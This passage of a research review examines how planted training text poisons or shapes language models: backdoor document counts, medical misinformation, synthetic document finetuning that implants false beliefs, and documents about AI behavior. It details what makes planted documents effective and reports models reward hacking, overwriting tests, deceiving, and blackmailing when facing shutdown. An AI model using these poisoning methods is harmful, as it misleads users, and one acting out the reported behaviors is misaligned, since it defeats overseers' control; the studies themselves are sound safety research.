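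The closest pair is hard to reconcile with the simple model. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on eleven times as much ordinary text as the 65-million one, and presumably on about eleven times as many pages about the brands. If planted and competing text had equal weight in the smaller model, the planted text's weight should have fallen from one half to about 9% in the larger one. Instead, the measured effect was slightly bigger in the larger model.

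One possible reason is that the larger model learned more from each example. Each model size was trained on only one corpus size, so the data can't distinguish this explanation from a rule that the number of documents matters regardless of corpus size. It may also be easier to shift a preference than to overturn a fact. The clean models showed almost no preference between the brands, perhaps because web pages praise both. A little extra text favoring one brand could then decide which ranks higher, even if it made up a tiny part of the training text about them.

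The design of Graf and colleagues' test limits what one can conclude from it. Each run used only 40 different planted texts. The researchers report an average of 37.5 words for similar texts, so the planted ones were probably about 50 tokens long. At that length, 260,000 tokens would mean about 130 repetitions of each text, and 52 million would mean about 26,000. A model could memorize the wording after that many repetitions without forming a broader preference. The 20 test texts for each pair of brands gave different reasons for the preference but had the same form as the planted ones.

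In the runs in the table, that form was a short exchange between a user and an assistant. Few ordinary web pages discuss these brands that way, so c may have been close to zero in the context tested, in which case the formula predicts this result. Two formats that were more natural gave shifts of 17.4 to 19.6 points, but the researchers tried them only at a share of 0.1%, where the effect had already leveled off, and again tested each base model in the format of its planted texts. A better test would ask about the brands in ways that the planted texts never used. All of these figures are for base models, and the effect was weaker after fine-tuning.

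### How often a fact has to appear

Research on ordinary facts gives some idea of how often a model must see a fact to learn it when nothing contradicts the text. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer questions more reliably when more of their training documents mention the people or things involved. Counting these documents tends to overstate how often a model saw a particular fact, because a page can mention a person without stating that fact.

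*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoided that problem by inserting invented facts a known number of times into the pretraining data of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over about the first 300 exposures and leveled off at around 1,000. The study cites an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li on purely synthetic text, in which models also needed about 1,000 exposures for near-perfect recall.

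These numbers are of the same order as the 250 documents for the gibberish backdoor, but that may be a coincidence, since the count depends on the model, the learning rate and the test. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) gives another reason for caution about any single figure. It trained several kinds of language model on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and measured recall as a curve over the number of encounters, because it identified no clear point at which a model goes from not knowing a fact to knowing it.

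*KoAGE* (2026), which tested models on recently coined Korean words, reports far smaller numbers. Words that were at most a year old when a model's training data ended appeared in a median of 6 documents in the researchers' corpus, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. Models did better on words with more mentions. But 6 is not an estimate of how many documents a model needs, because the corpus is only a stand-in for the models' real training data, which may contain many more pages with the same word.

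*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) provides evidence against the formula's prediction that obscure subjects are the easiest to influence because few pages compete. When the researchers continued the pretraining of small open models on documents with updated facts, the models learned almost nothing about rarely mentioned entities. They learned facts about frequently mentioned entities but soon lost them. The best predictor of whether a model would learn a new fact was how often the entity had appeared in the original training data.

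In a long run with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, recall peaked after three to five passes through the documents and then collapsed, although perplexity on the same documents stayed low. The run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so training from scratch might work better. Still, a model may need some familiarity with a subject before it can learn anything from a few new documents.

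Most of this evidence roughly fits the idea that planted text must meet two requirements. It must appear often enough for the model to learn it, which may take a few hundred exposures, and it must not be outweighed by other text on the same point. If only 50 pages competed with a planted claim, the first requirement would matter most, and 250 documents might be enough even in a very large corpus, as long as the competing pages stayed few. But a claim with 100,000 competing pages would need another 100,000 documents just to match them, and that number would rise as the corpus grew.

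### False medical text

Medicine has a great deal of competing text. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced small parts of The Pile, a widely used training collection, with medical misinformation written by a language model. TechSpot reports that The Pile contained more than 14 million references to the 60 topics they chose. That averages about 230,000 per topic.

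The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in a medical field. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects. The researchers then replaced only one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines, which still raised the rate of harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, according to a passage from the study quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

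If 2,000 articles competed with 230,000 others, the formula would give them a weight of just under 1%. The measured effect of 4.8% looks larger, but the two numbers aren't really comparable, because the 4.8% describes harmful answers in general and not the probability of one particular claim. Most pages that mention a vaccine also don't address any given falsehood about it, so there must be far fewer documents on the same point than references to the vaccine.

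Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. Both the corpus and the number of articles are twenty times as large as in their experiment, so they seem to have assumed that the attack's success depends on the share of planted articles. If it depends on the number instead, 2,000 articles would still be enough. Neither figure comes from an experiment at that scale. To find out which is right, researchers would have to plant the same articles in corpora with different amounts of ordinary medical text and train a model of the same size on each.

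### Damage to the whole model

Planted text can also make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage roughly follows the power law Δ ≈ C · εᵃ, where ε is the planted share. Halder and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with planted passages that led into either gibberish or French. They compared each model with one of the same design and training schedule trained only on clean data, then fitted C and a to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the share falls. Cutting the share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a hundredth if a is 1, to a tenth if a is 0.5, and to a ten-thousandth if a is 2.

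A standard argument gives an exponent of 2. Training on clean text minimizes the model's error, and near that minimum the error grows with the square of the distance the weights move. Planted text moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, so the error grows with ε². But Halder and colleagues measured exponents that weren't whole numbers and that changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

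The researchers' explanation depends on how much clean data there is about each thing the model has to learn. They derived it for a simplified form of linear regression in which every feature has its own examples. When a feature has only a few clean examples, they can't outweigh even one planted example, which seriously damages that feature. Lowering the share of planted examples reduces the number of damaged features but not the damage to each one. When every feature has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the planted ones everywhere. In one worked case, the exponent was 0.5 with scarce data and 1 with ample data. This resembles the difference between a small and a large c in n/(n+c), but extending the regression result to real language models rests on assumptions that the researchers haven't yet established.

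The power law is consistent with the count rule because it describes the model's performance on ordinary text, without a trigger. Halder and colleagues also tested their models on text with planted passages, but didn't use those results to fit the law. They worked with larger shares than backdoor studies do, and they caution that the law may not extend to very small ones. If it did extend to 0.00016%, the share that 250 documents make up in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the damage to performance on ordinary text would probably be too small to notice, even in a model that reliably produces gibberish after the trigger.

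## Implanting factual beliefs with synthetic documents

The best evidence on what it takes to implant a factual belief comes from synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model further on machine-written documents. Safety researchers use SDF to give a finished assistant a chosen belief, then question the assistant to find out what it now treats as true.

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) tested false claims at several levels of plausibility. Six months later, in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how closely an implanted belief resembles ordinary knowledge. In both studies, synthetic document finetuning (SDF) worked well when the false claim was plausible and much less well when it contradicted basic knowledge.

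### Baking a cake at 450°F

Both groups used much the same procedure and tested it on the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F.

Implanting a belief starts with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, reasons and consequences. In the description Wang and colleagues used, bakers also put frozen butter in the batter. The detail helps keep the later documents consistent. For example, if the claim were that gravity follows a different law, the documents would have to agree on whether a year is still the same length.

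A language model reduces this description to a list of key facts. For each fact, it lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then comes up with specific ideas for each kind and writes several documents per idea. Finally, it revises every document to remove leftover placeholders and any accidental statement of the true fact. One training text that Slocum and colleagues print is a conversation about a baking course. It explains that the higher heat gives a dark crust and a quick, even rise, and it names a real baking textbook as an authority.

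Their documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the usual set of 40,000 came to 20 million tokens. Generating a set cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with another.

The researchers then train the already post-trained model on the documents by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. The marker is part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to produce it. Without these two measures, the model tends to bring up the implanted subject where it doesn't belong. In one example, a model trained on false claims about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentions the drug to someone choosing a career in healthcare policy.

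Testing comes last. Wang and colleagues used four kinds of question:

- multiple-choice questions about details of the false account
- multiple-choice questions with the true and the false claim as options
- open questions, with a second model judging which claim the answer fits
- a side-by-side test, in which the model gets full descriptions of both accounts and has to reason about which is more likely

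The side-by-side test is the hardest to pass because it shows the model the true claim and gives it reason to doubt the implanted one. For the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues also set tasks that never mention baking temperature, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. That budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. They printed one answer from a Qwen model that had learned the cake claim. Its reasoning ran to nearly 1,000 tokens and included the common advice of 350°F, but the final answer was still 450°F.

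### Twelve false claims

Wang and colleagues chose four claims at each of three levels of plausibility. All twelve are false.

| Class | Implanted claims |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | The singer Liam Payne survived October 2024; a Jeju Air jet landed safely at Muan that December; the head of UnitedHealthcare survived the attack on him; Donald Trump announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway |
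| Events before that date | A judge upheld Elon Musk's Tesla pay package; twelve countries bid for the 2034 World Cup; the founder of Cash App died in a dispute over cryptocurrency regulation; a passenger came to Jordan Neely's aid on a New York subway train |
| Egregiously false | Cakes bake at 450°F; gravity weakens with the cube of distance; astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024; the results of arithmetic depend on where one is |

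The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually on 40,000 documents per claim, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B and two other models. Training raised the model's scores on the multiple-choice and open questions in every plausibility class. Scores on the side-by-side test fell steadily from the most plausible class to the least.

The high scores for recent events should be discounted somewhat. The researchers had picked surprising true events, so even an untrained model often rated the false version as more likely. The scores also exclude open questions about events that the models declined to answer as too recent. Trained models declined about 20% of the time and untrained models about 50%.

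A model can hold an implanted belief in one setting and not in another, as Haiku did with the gravity claim. When Haiku was given a physics problem, it calculated with the false inverse cube law. When it saw both laws side by side, it recognized that gravity follows an inverse square law. A user who asks only for a calculation would therefore get a wrong answer.

The researchers also looked for belief inside the model with a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They ran 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish translations through the model and computed

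d = μ(true) − μ(false)

where μ is the average activation for each kind of statement and d is the direction that separates them. The probe then sorted true from false statements about cities and number sizes with about 95% accuracy. For the implanted claims it generally gave the opposite of the right answer, placing the false statement further toward "true" than the correct one.

Several attempts to dislodge the beliefs had little effect. Scores stayed about the same when the researchers asked the questions in other languages or when they trained the model further on mathematical reasoning. Telling the model that it had just learned something false lowered the side-by-side scores only slightly. Giving it the true account in its instructions had a larger effect and reversed its choices on the multiple-choice questions that offered both claims.

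More capable models were no harder to mislead. Across three Claude models of increasing ability, belief in the egregious claims stayed roughly constant.

### Three tests of depth

A model might give the false answer without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other ways of introducing a claim. The first asserted the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation, using the most effective of 20 prompts. The second, AlphaEdit, directly edits the weights linking a subject to a fact about it. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They added a fourth class of claim, "subtle" technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.

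Their first test was whether the model uses the claim when reasoning about distantly related questions. Models trained on the false law of gravity, for instance, changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Both prompting and SDF passed, except on some egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't help. But the comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because such methods replace one short association, like the capital of France, and the researchers were implanting whole stories.

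The second test was whether the implanted belief withstood a challenge, and prompting failed this test too. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%, then told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. The SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models answered that voters had defeated it. SDF models also maintained the claim through four rounds of argument with a second model, often by inventing ways to reconcile it with the objections.

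Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers had a Qwen model reason for up to 1,200 tokens and found no consistent drop in belief. The model started with one answer and ended with the other in at most 10% of cases.

The best evidence that an SDF model isn't just pretending to believe a claim comes from scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm. In these scenarios, an SDF model gave the false answer far more often than a model told to pretend that the claim was true, at least for the subtle claims and the events before the training cutoff.

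Belief in the claims implanted by SDF dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned the full true account. A model that hadn't been trained on the synthetic documents adopted the falsehood about as readily when its search returned the false account, so the drop wasn't due to the model recognizing the truth. For a chatbot that looks things up, the pages it retrieves may therefore matter more than the planted documents it was trained on.

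The third test was whether the model represents the false claim internally the way it represents true ones. Ordinary truth probes classified most SDF claims as true. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 items and used it to classify the remaining one. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

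A probe that flags an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe relied partly on a quirk of the synthetic documents, which use words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. Because of the same quirk, models that were asked whether they had any surprising beliefs often named the implanted one.

SDF fell short in all three tests on claims that contradict basic knowledge. Models used some of these claims in their work but often identified them as false when asked to criticize a text that contained them, and the stricter probes distinguished these claims from real knowledge. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before SDF accounted for about 60% of the variation in outcomes between claims on most measures. This suggests that a writer's chances of implanting a false claim depend heavily on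 what the model has already learned.

### Which documents change a model's answers

Wang and colleagues initially reported that the revision step greatly increased belief. In June 2025 they found a bug that had kept the full description of the false world from the program that wrote the first drafts, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. The error showed how much inconsistent documents weaken the implanted belief.

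Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents matter. They began with documents that were vague, inconsistent and full of placeholders, and had a model improve one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with the description helped a great deal, as did stating the claim more directly. Making them look more realistic mattered much less.

The researchers rewrote the documents to quote well-known experts and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and found no measurable difference in how well the models learned the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also changed much more of the text than changing the sources did, so the cause is unclear.

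The researchers varied how many different prompts they used to generate the documents, keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Training on paraphrases was enough for the model to repeat the claim when asked directly, but it used the claim in distant reasoning much more often after training on varied documents. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that a million tokens of paraphrases did about as well as a million tokens of documents on the side-by-side test.

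The training doesn't seem to depend on the model believing the documents are genuine. The original Llama model rated most of the documents as highly likely to be machine-written, and training on them still changed its answers. Slocum and colleagues also opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. When asked, the model could easily tell from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy. The notice weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones.

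Only one kind of warning fully prevented the model from believing the false facts. The researchers trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the facts were true. When they tested it without the instruction, it answered correctly. They suspect the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A similar instruction at the top of documents only partly prevented the belief.

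Wang and colleagues tested whether synthetic documents work differently from ordinary pages, which would make these findings less relevant to the open web. They collected real news about events that happened after the model's training cutoff and trained on equal amounts of real and synthetic text. The two kinds of text worked about equally well.

### How many documents a belief takes

Most SDF experiments use a fixed, generous number of documents, so they show that this number is enough, but not whether fewer would work. For example, for its standard SDF models, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used 10,000 documents per fact and didn't try fewer.

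They also report a much smaller figure, 200 to 500 documents per fact, but it doesn't show that 200 documents can implant a belief. The figure comes from a different method, in which they trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, each document preceded by a statement of its fact. They then tested the model on new facts that they stated in the prompt. The training had taught the model to go along with whatever fact it found in the prompt.

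The tests that did vary the amount of training are these:

| Study | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents | Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000, and kept growing with more |
| Slocum and colleagues | Number of distinct documents, with the total amount of training fixed | Far fewer sufficed for plausible claims; for one egregious claim, belief fell from 80% with 40,000 to 50% with 2,000 |
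| Wang and colleagues | Number of documents, mostly between 10,000 and 80,000 | More documents gave stronger belief in every model |
| Wang and colleagues | Number of passes through the same documents | More passes gave stronger belief in Llama 3.3 70B |

In the first of these tests, 10,000 documents was the smallest number that reliably produced strong belief on direct questions, and only for the subtle claims and the events before the training cutoff. Results for the egregious claims and on the side-by-side test kept improving up to 40,000 documents. The researchers tried nothing between 2,000 and 10,000, so the threshold for a plausible claim could lie anywhere in that range.

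The second test separates the number of distinct documents from the number of exposures. A model that trains on 2,000 documents for as long as it would on 40,000 trains on each one about 20 times. For a plausible claim, then, much of the larger sets' effect comes from repetition, and a writer whose text appears in many copies might need fewer separate pieces.

The SDF test used 8 to 40 times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor but only 2 to 12 times as much text, because its documents were shorter. Souly and colleagues' 250 backdoor documents held about 420,000 tokens, while the 2,000 to 10,000 documents in the SDF test held 1 to 5 million. The difference in tokens is surprisingly modest, given that the implanted beliefs have to displace something the model already knows.

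### Why the counts don't carry over to web pages

An SDF run increases the documents' effect by concentrating them. Slocum and colleagues trained on eight documents at a time, from a mix with one ordinary web page for each document that supported the claim. In pretraining for the smaller Olmo 3 model, a single 500-token page would make up one part in 8,400 of a batch. If all 40,000 cake documents were scattered through that model's pretraining data, one would appear about every 35 batches, with nearly 300,000 pages' worth of other text for each.

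The researchers also train the model on the documents last and test it right afterward, so no later training can weaken or overwrite the belief. Further training on mathematics didn't weaken the beliefs in Wang and colleagues' test, but a full round of post-training is much broader.

Finally, the trainer decides what else is in the training data. The cake documents all agree with each other, no filter discards any of them, and only an occasional page in the ordinary web text has a recipe that calls for 350°F. Such recipes are common on the open web, where the model would keep training on them alongside the planted pages.

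This concentration leaves detectable traces in the model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. Slocum and colleagues found the same bias after SDF, even when the model was processing unrelated web pages. Mixing in ordinary text weakened the bias, which suggests that a belief learned from widely scattered pages would be harder to detect.

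Some of the differences may make web publishing more effective. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only added weights, but Wang and colleagues found that training all the weights, as pretraining does, implanted egregious claims more strongly. Some documents may also add little when they are densely packed, as Souly and colleagues found for the German backdoor. The SDF counts could therefore be too high for an obscure claim that no other page disputes, but they are probably much too low for a claim that many pages contradict, such as the one about cake temperature.

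### Inserting the documents earlier in training

A direct test would insert the documents before post-training and then run post-training as usual. Few researchers can afford to do this for every experiment. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a cheaper approximation, which they call grafting. They train on the synthetic documents starting from the base model, record the change in its weights, and add that change to the finished assistant:

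θ(grafted) = θ(assistant) + Δ

Here Δ is the change in the base model's weights from training on the documents. The assistant's weights are the base model's plus the changes from post-training, so the sum is the base model's weights plus both changes. This assumes, as an approximation, that post-training would have made the same changes if the documents had come first.

They tested five false claims on Qwen3-14B. The belief score was 10 out of 100 before training, 93 after ordinary SDF on the finished assistant, and 82 after grafting. Ordinary SDF also lowered the model's average on several ability tests from 79 to 64, while the grafted model averaged 78. In related experiments with other documents, models began to treat fiction as fact. Ordinary SDF raised the probability Qwen gave to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%.

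So a base model can learn a factual belief and keep it almost at full strength after post-training turns it into an assistant. Much of the unintended damage to models in SDF experiments seems to come from training on the documents after post-training, which would not happen with a web publisher's text.

Nutter and colleagues also carried out the full sequence once, with documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare. They trained Qwen's base model on these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. The documents mention invented companies and people, so the researchers could measure whether the model believed these were real. The finished model and the models made by grafting and by ordinary SDF all gave them a 94% to 95% chance of being real, compared with 53% for a model never trained on the documents. The finished model's belief in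 unrelated made-up things rose by only 5 percentage points. It scored 92% on a school mathematics test, while the ordinary SDF model fell to 3%.

The behavior that the documents described was less clear in the midtrained model, which scored 46 out of 100, compared with 66 after ordinary SDF and 29 with no such documents. Evidently, a model can keep the facts from its midtraining documents even when those documents have a fairly weak influence on its behavior after post-training.

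A starker example came from a larger model, a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron that earlier researchers had midtrained on documents about how an AI should behave. Before post-training, it never used blackmail in a test scenario, whereas a comparison model did so 19% of the time. Nutter and colleagues tested the versions released after supervised fine-tuning and found rates of 31.5% for the midtrained model and 37% for the comparison model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 45%.

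The only full run on factual beliefs used Qwen, and its conditions favored the planted beliefs. The planted documents made up half of the midtraining text, and post-training used 200,000 examples, a fraction of what a commercial developer uses. By comparison, the 20 million tokens of a standard synthetic document finetuning set would have made up 0.02% of the text in one of Olmo 3's midtraining runs.

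## Changing a model's dispositions with documents about AI

A model that learns a false oven temperature will get cake recipes wrong. A claim about AI assistants could have much wider effects, because developers train the model to write the part of an AI assistant. The model then continues every conversation with whatever such an assistant would probably write. If the training data describes AI assistants as flatterers, the model becomes more likely to flatter users, even when their questions have nothing to do with AI. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the description that affects the answer isn't in the prompt.

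Two results fit this account. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved much less when the AI was named Claude. Under other names, it may have fallen back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents favoring animal welfare. The model scored higher on a test of compassion toward animals when the documents linked that compassion to AI assistants than when they never mentioned AI.

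### Discussing reward hacking without showing it

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as altering a program's tests so that broken code passes. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on documents that only discuss this behavior can make the behavior more common.

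Researchers had a language model write two sets of documents. In one set, Claude always reward hacks when it can, and in the other it never does. Both sets used words about AI and rewards equally often, and neither contained an example of a model reward hacking. They trained several base models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications.

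Training the largest model on the first set raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training it on the second set instead lowered the rate to 3.5%. In a Claude Haiku model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. But one fairly large model didn't respond to the first set, and the smallest didn't improve with the second. Severe cheating remained very rare. After light further training on answer format, the Haiku model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set.

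Realistic post-training eliminated the increase in test overwriting and almost all of the increase in deception. Some milder effects remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Hu, Wright and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning trains the model on text from other sources, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers.

A disposition that post-training has suppressed may still affect a model later. In one run, supervised fine-tuning reduced signs of reward seeking to very low levels in all the models. The researchers then trained the models on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those trained on the first set of documents reasoned about maximizing their reward much more often than the others.

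### Can warnings about AI come true?

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. According to the hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment*, models trained on this text become more likely to act that way. A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

The AI Futures Project has an interest in the question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of this kind. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, even though few fictional robots behave that way. The group points out that the reward-hacking documents came at the end of training, where they have an unusually strong effect, and that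 post-training then removed most of that effect. It thinks any single story has very little influence. If the hypothesis were true, it adds, developers could filter such stories out or add stories about AI systems that behave well.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, the researchers added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text at both stages. In the positive documents, the AI chooses the action its developers would want, and in the negative ones it chooses a harmful alternative.

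To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents favoring each answer in similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook material on AI safety and had no matching documents.

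The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column shows results for models that had gone through post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | After post-training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Web text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
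| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Negative documents in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Positive documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Positive documents in a short final stage | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Positive documents had a much larger effect than filtering, and the effect carried over fully to questions without matching documents. Negative documents had little effect when the researchers spread them through all of training, raising the rate from 45% to 51%, about the 50% expected from random answers. Adding them late produced rates of 60% to 74%, which is much clearer evidence that negative text can produce a harmful preference.

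After post-training, the model that trained on negative documents throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the model with no added documents. Its rate was 21%, half that of the models that trained on negative documents only near the end, even though it trained on ten times as much negative text. The amount of negative text therefore doesn't predict the outcome by itself. The researchers suggest that heavy exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to suppress in post-training.

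The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, about 46 billion tokens, which gives an estimate of how much text competed with the 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents. If all this text had equal weight, the formula n/(n+c) would give the synthetic documents a weight of about 10%. The drop from 45% to 9% is far larger than we would expect from that weight. But the filter was broad, and most of the pages it removed probably don't describe an AI assistant making a choice, so much less text may have competed with the documents.

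It probably also helped that the documents closely resembled the test. The unmatched questions came from different sources, but they had the same format and covered the same kinds of risk. When Tice and colleagues instead used 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, the improvement was far smaller. Many of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, and these stories seldom involved the high-stakes choices in the questions.

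The researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, and the finished models were too weak to test on long tasks or tool use. Their post-training could also have been better. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size trained without these added documents, made misaligned choices only 8% of the time when given the same instruction. So positive documents can improve a model, but other training choices can apparently improve it as much.

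### A test at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, researchers trained one copy on 230,000 positive documents, about 340 million tokens, and a second copy on the same number of negative ones. A third copy skipped this step. The researchers then gave all three copies reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

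On Tice and colleagues' questions, the positive documents gave the best scores and the negative ones the worst, as expected. The differences among the three models were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the unmatched questions. All three models chose the aligned answer much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

This order did not hold on a set of chat tests that were less like the training material. Some of the tests were based on real ChatGPT conversations that had tended to produce deceptive answers. The model with positive documents and the model with negative documents scored about the same on all but two tests. The positive model did better in a scenario that tempts an AI to blackmail someone, and the negative model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model with no added documents on every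 chat test.

In the *agentic* tests, the model had to carry out a task by taking actions. Some checked for secret rule-breaking, and others used programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

The researchers tentatively suggest why the negative model scored well. Documents about AI misbehavior may make the subject more prominent in the model, however the stories end, and the model may then learn good conduct more quickly during reinforcement learning. Scores on most of the chat tests rose more during reinforcement learning than the documents had changed them. The researchers add that 340 million tokens may not have been enough, that documents might work better earlier in training, and that other kinds of document might generalize more broadly.

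### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies agree on the questions they share, except for the size of the effect. They differ mainly on how far the effect extends, which only OpenAI tested. Tice and colleagues' models might have failed the chat and agentic tests too.

The amount of text doesn't explain the difference well. Tice and colleagues got large effects from 500 million tokens in midtraining, which isn't much more than 340 million. A stronger model could need more text, but the evidence on backdoors and false beliefs gives little reason to expect that.

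Post-training is a more likely cause. Tice and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and preference training but no reinforcement learning, while the OpenAI models were trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before answering. A model that reasons through a scenario has more opportunity to identify the right answer, so its first inclination may matter less.

But reinforcement learning doesn't always erase the effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI characters who act in line with it. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the models' rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a scenario where a company was about to shut them down. In a separate experiment with the constitution documents, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

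That reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. This difference may explain why the documents' effect survived the first training but mostly disappeared after OpenAI's, although the documents and models also differed.

Kutasov and colleagues also had more success with fiction than Tice and colleagues did. In their tests, just 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehavior. In a later experiment, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories narrated how the AI character thought through a difficult situation. That may make them more useful than novels that only portray a pleasant robot, but the researchers aren't sure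 which features matter. Anthropic has used these methods in every Claude model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

### Documents followed by examples

Documents can also influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents explaining a *model spec*, a developer's description of how its model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that followed the spec.

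In the simplest experiment, two 8-billion-parameter Llama models were first trained on documents explaining why the assistant prefers some cheeses to others. One model's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both models were then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these cheese preferences. The first model went on to favor cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Because the conversations fitted both explanations, the documents determined how each model generalized.

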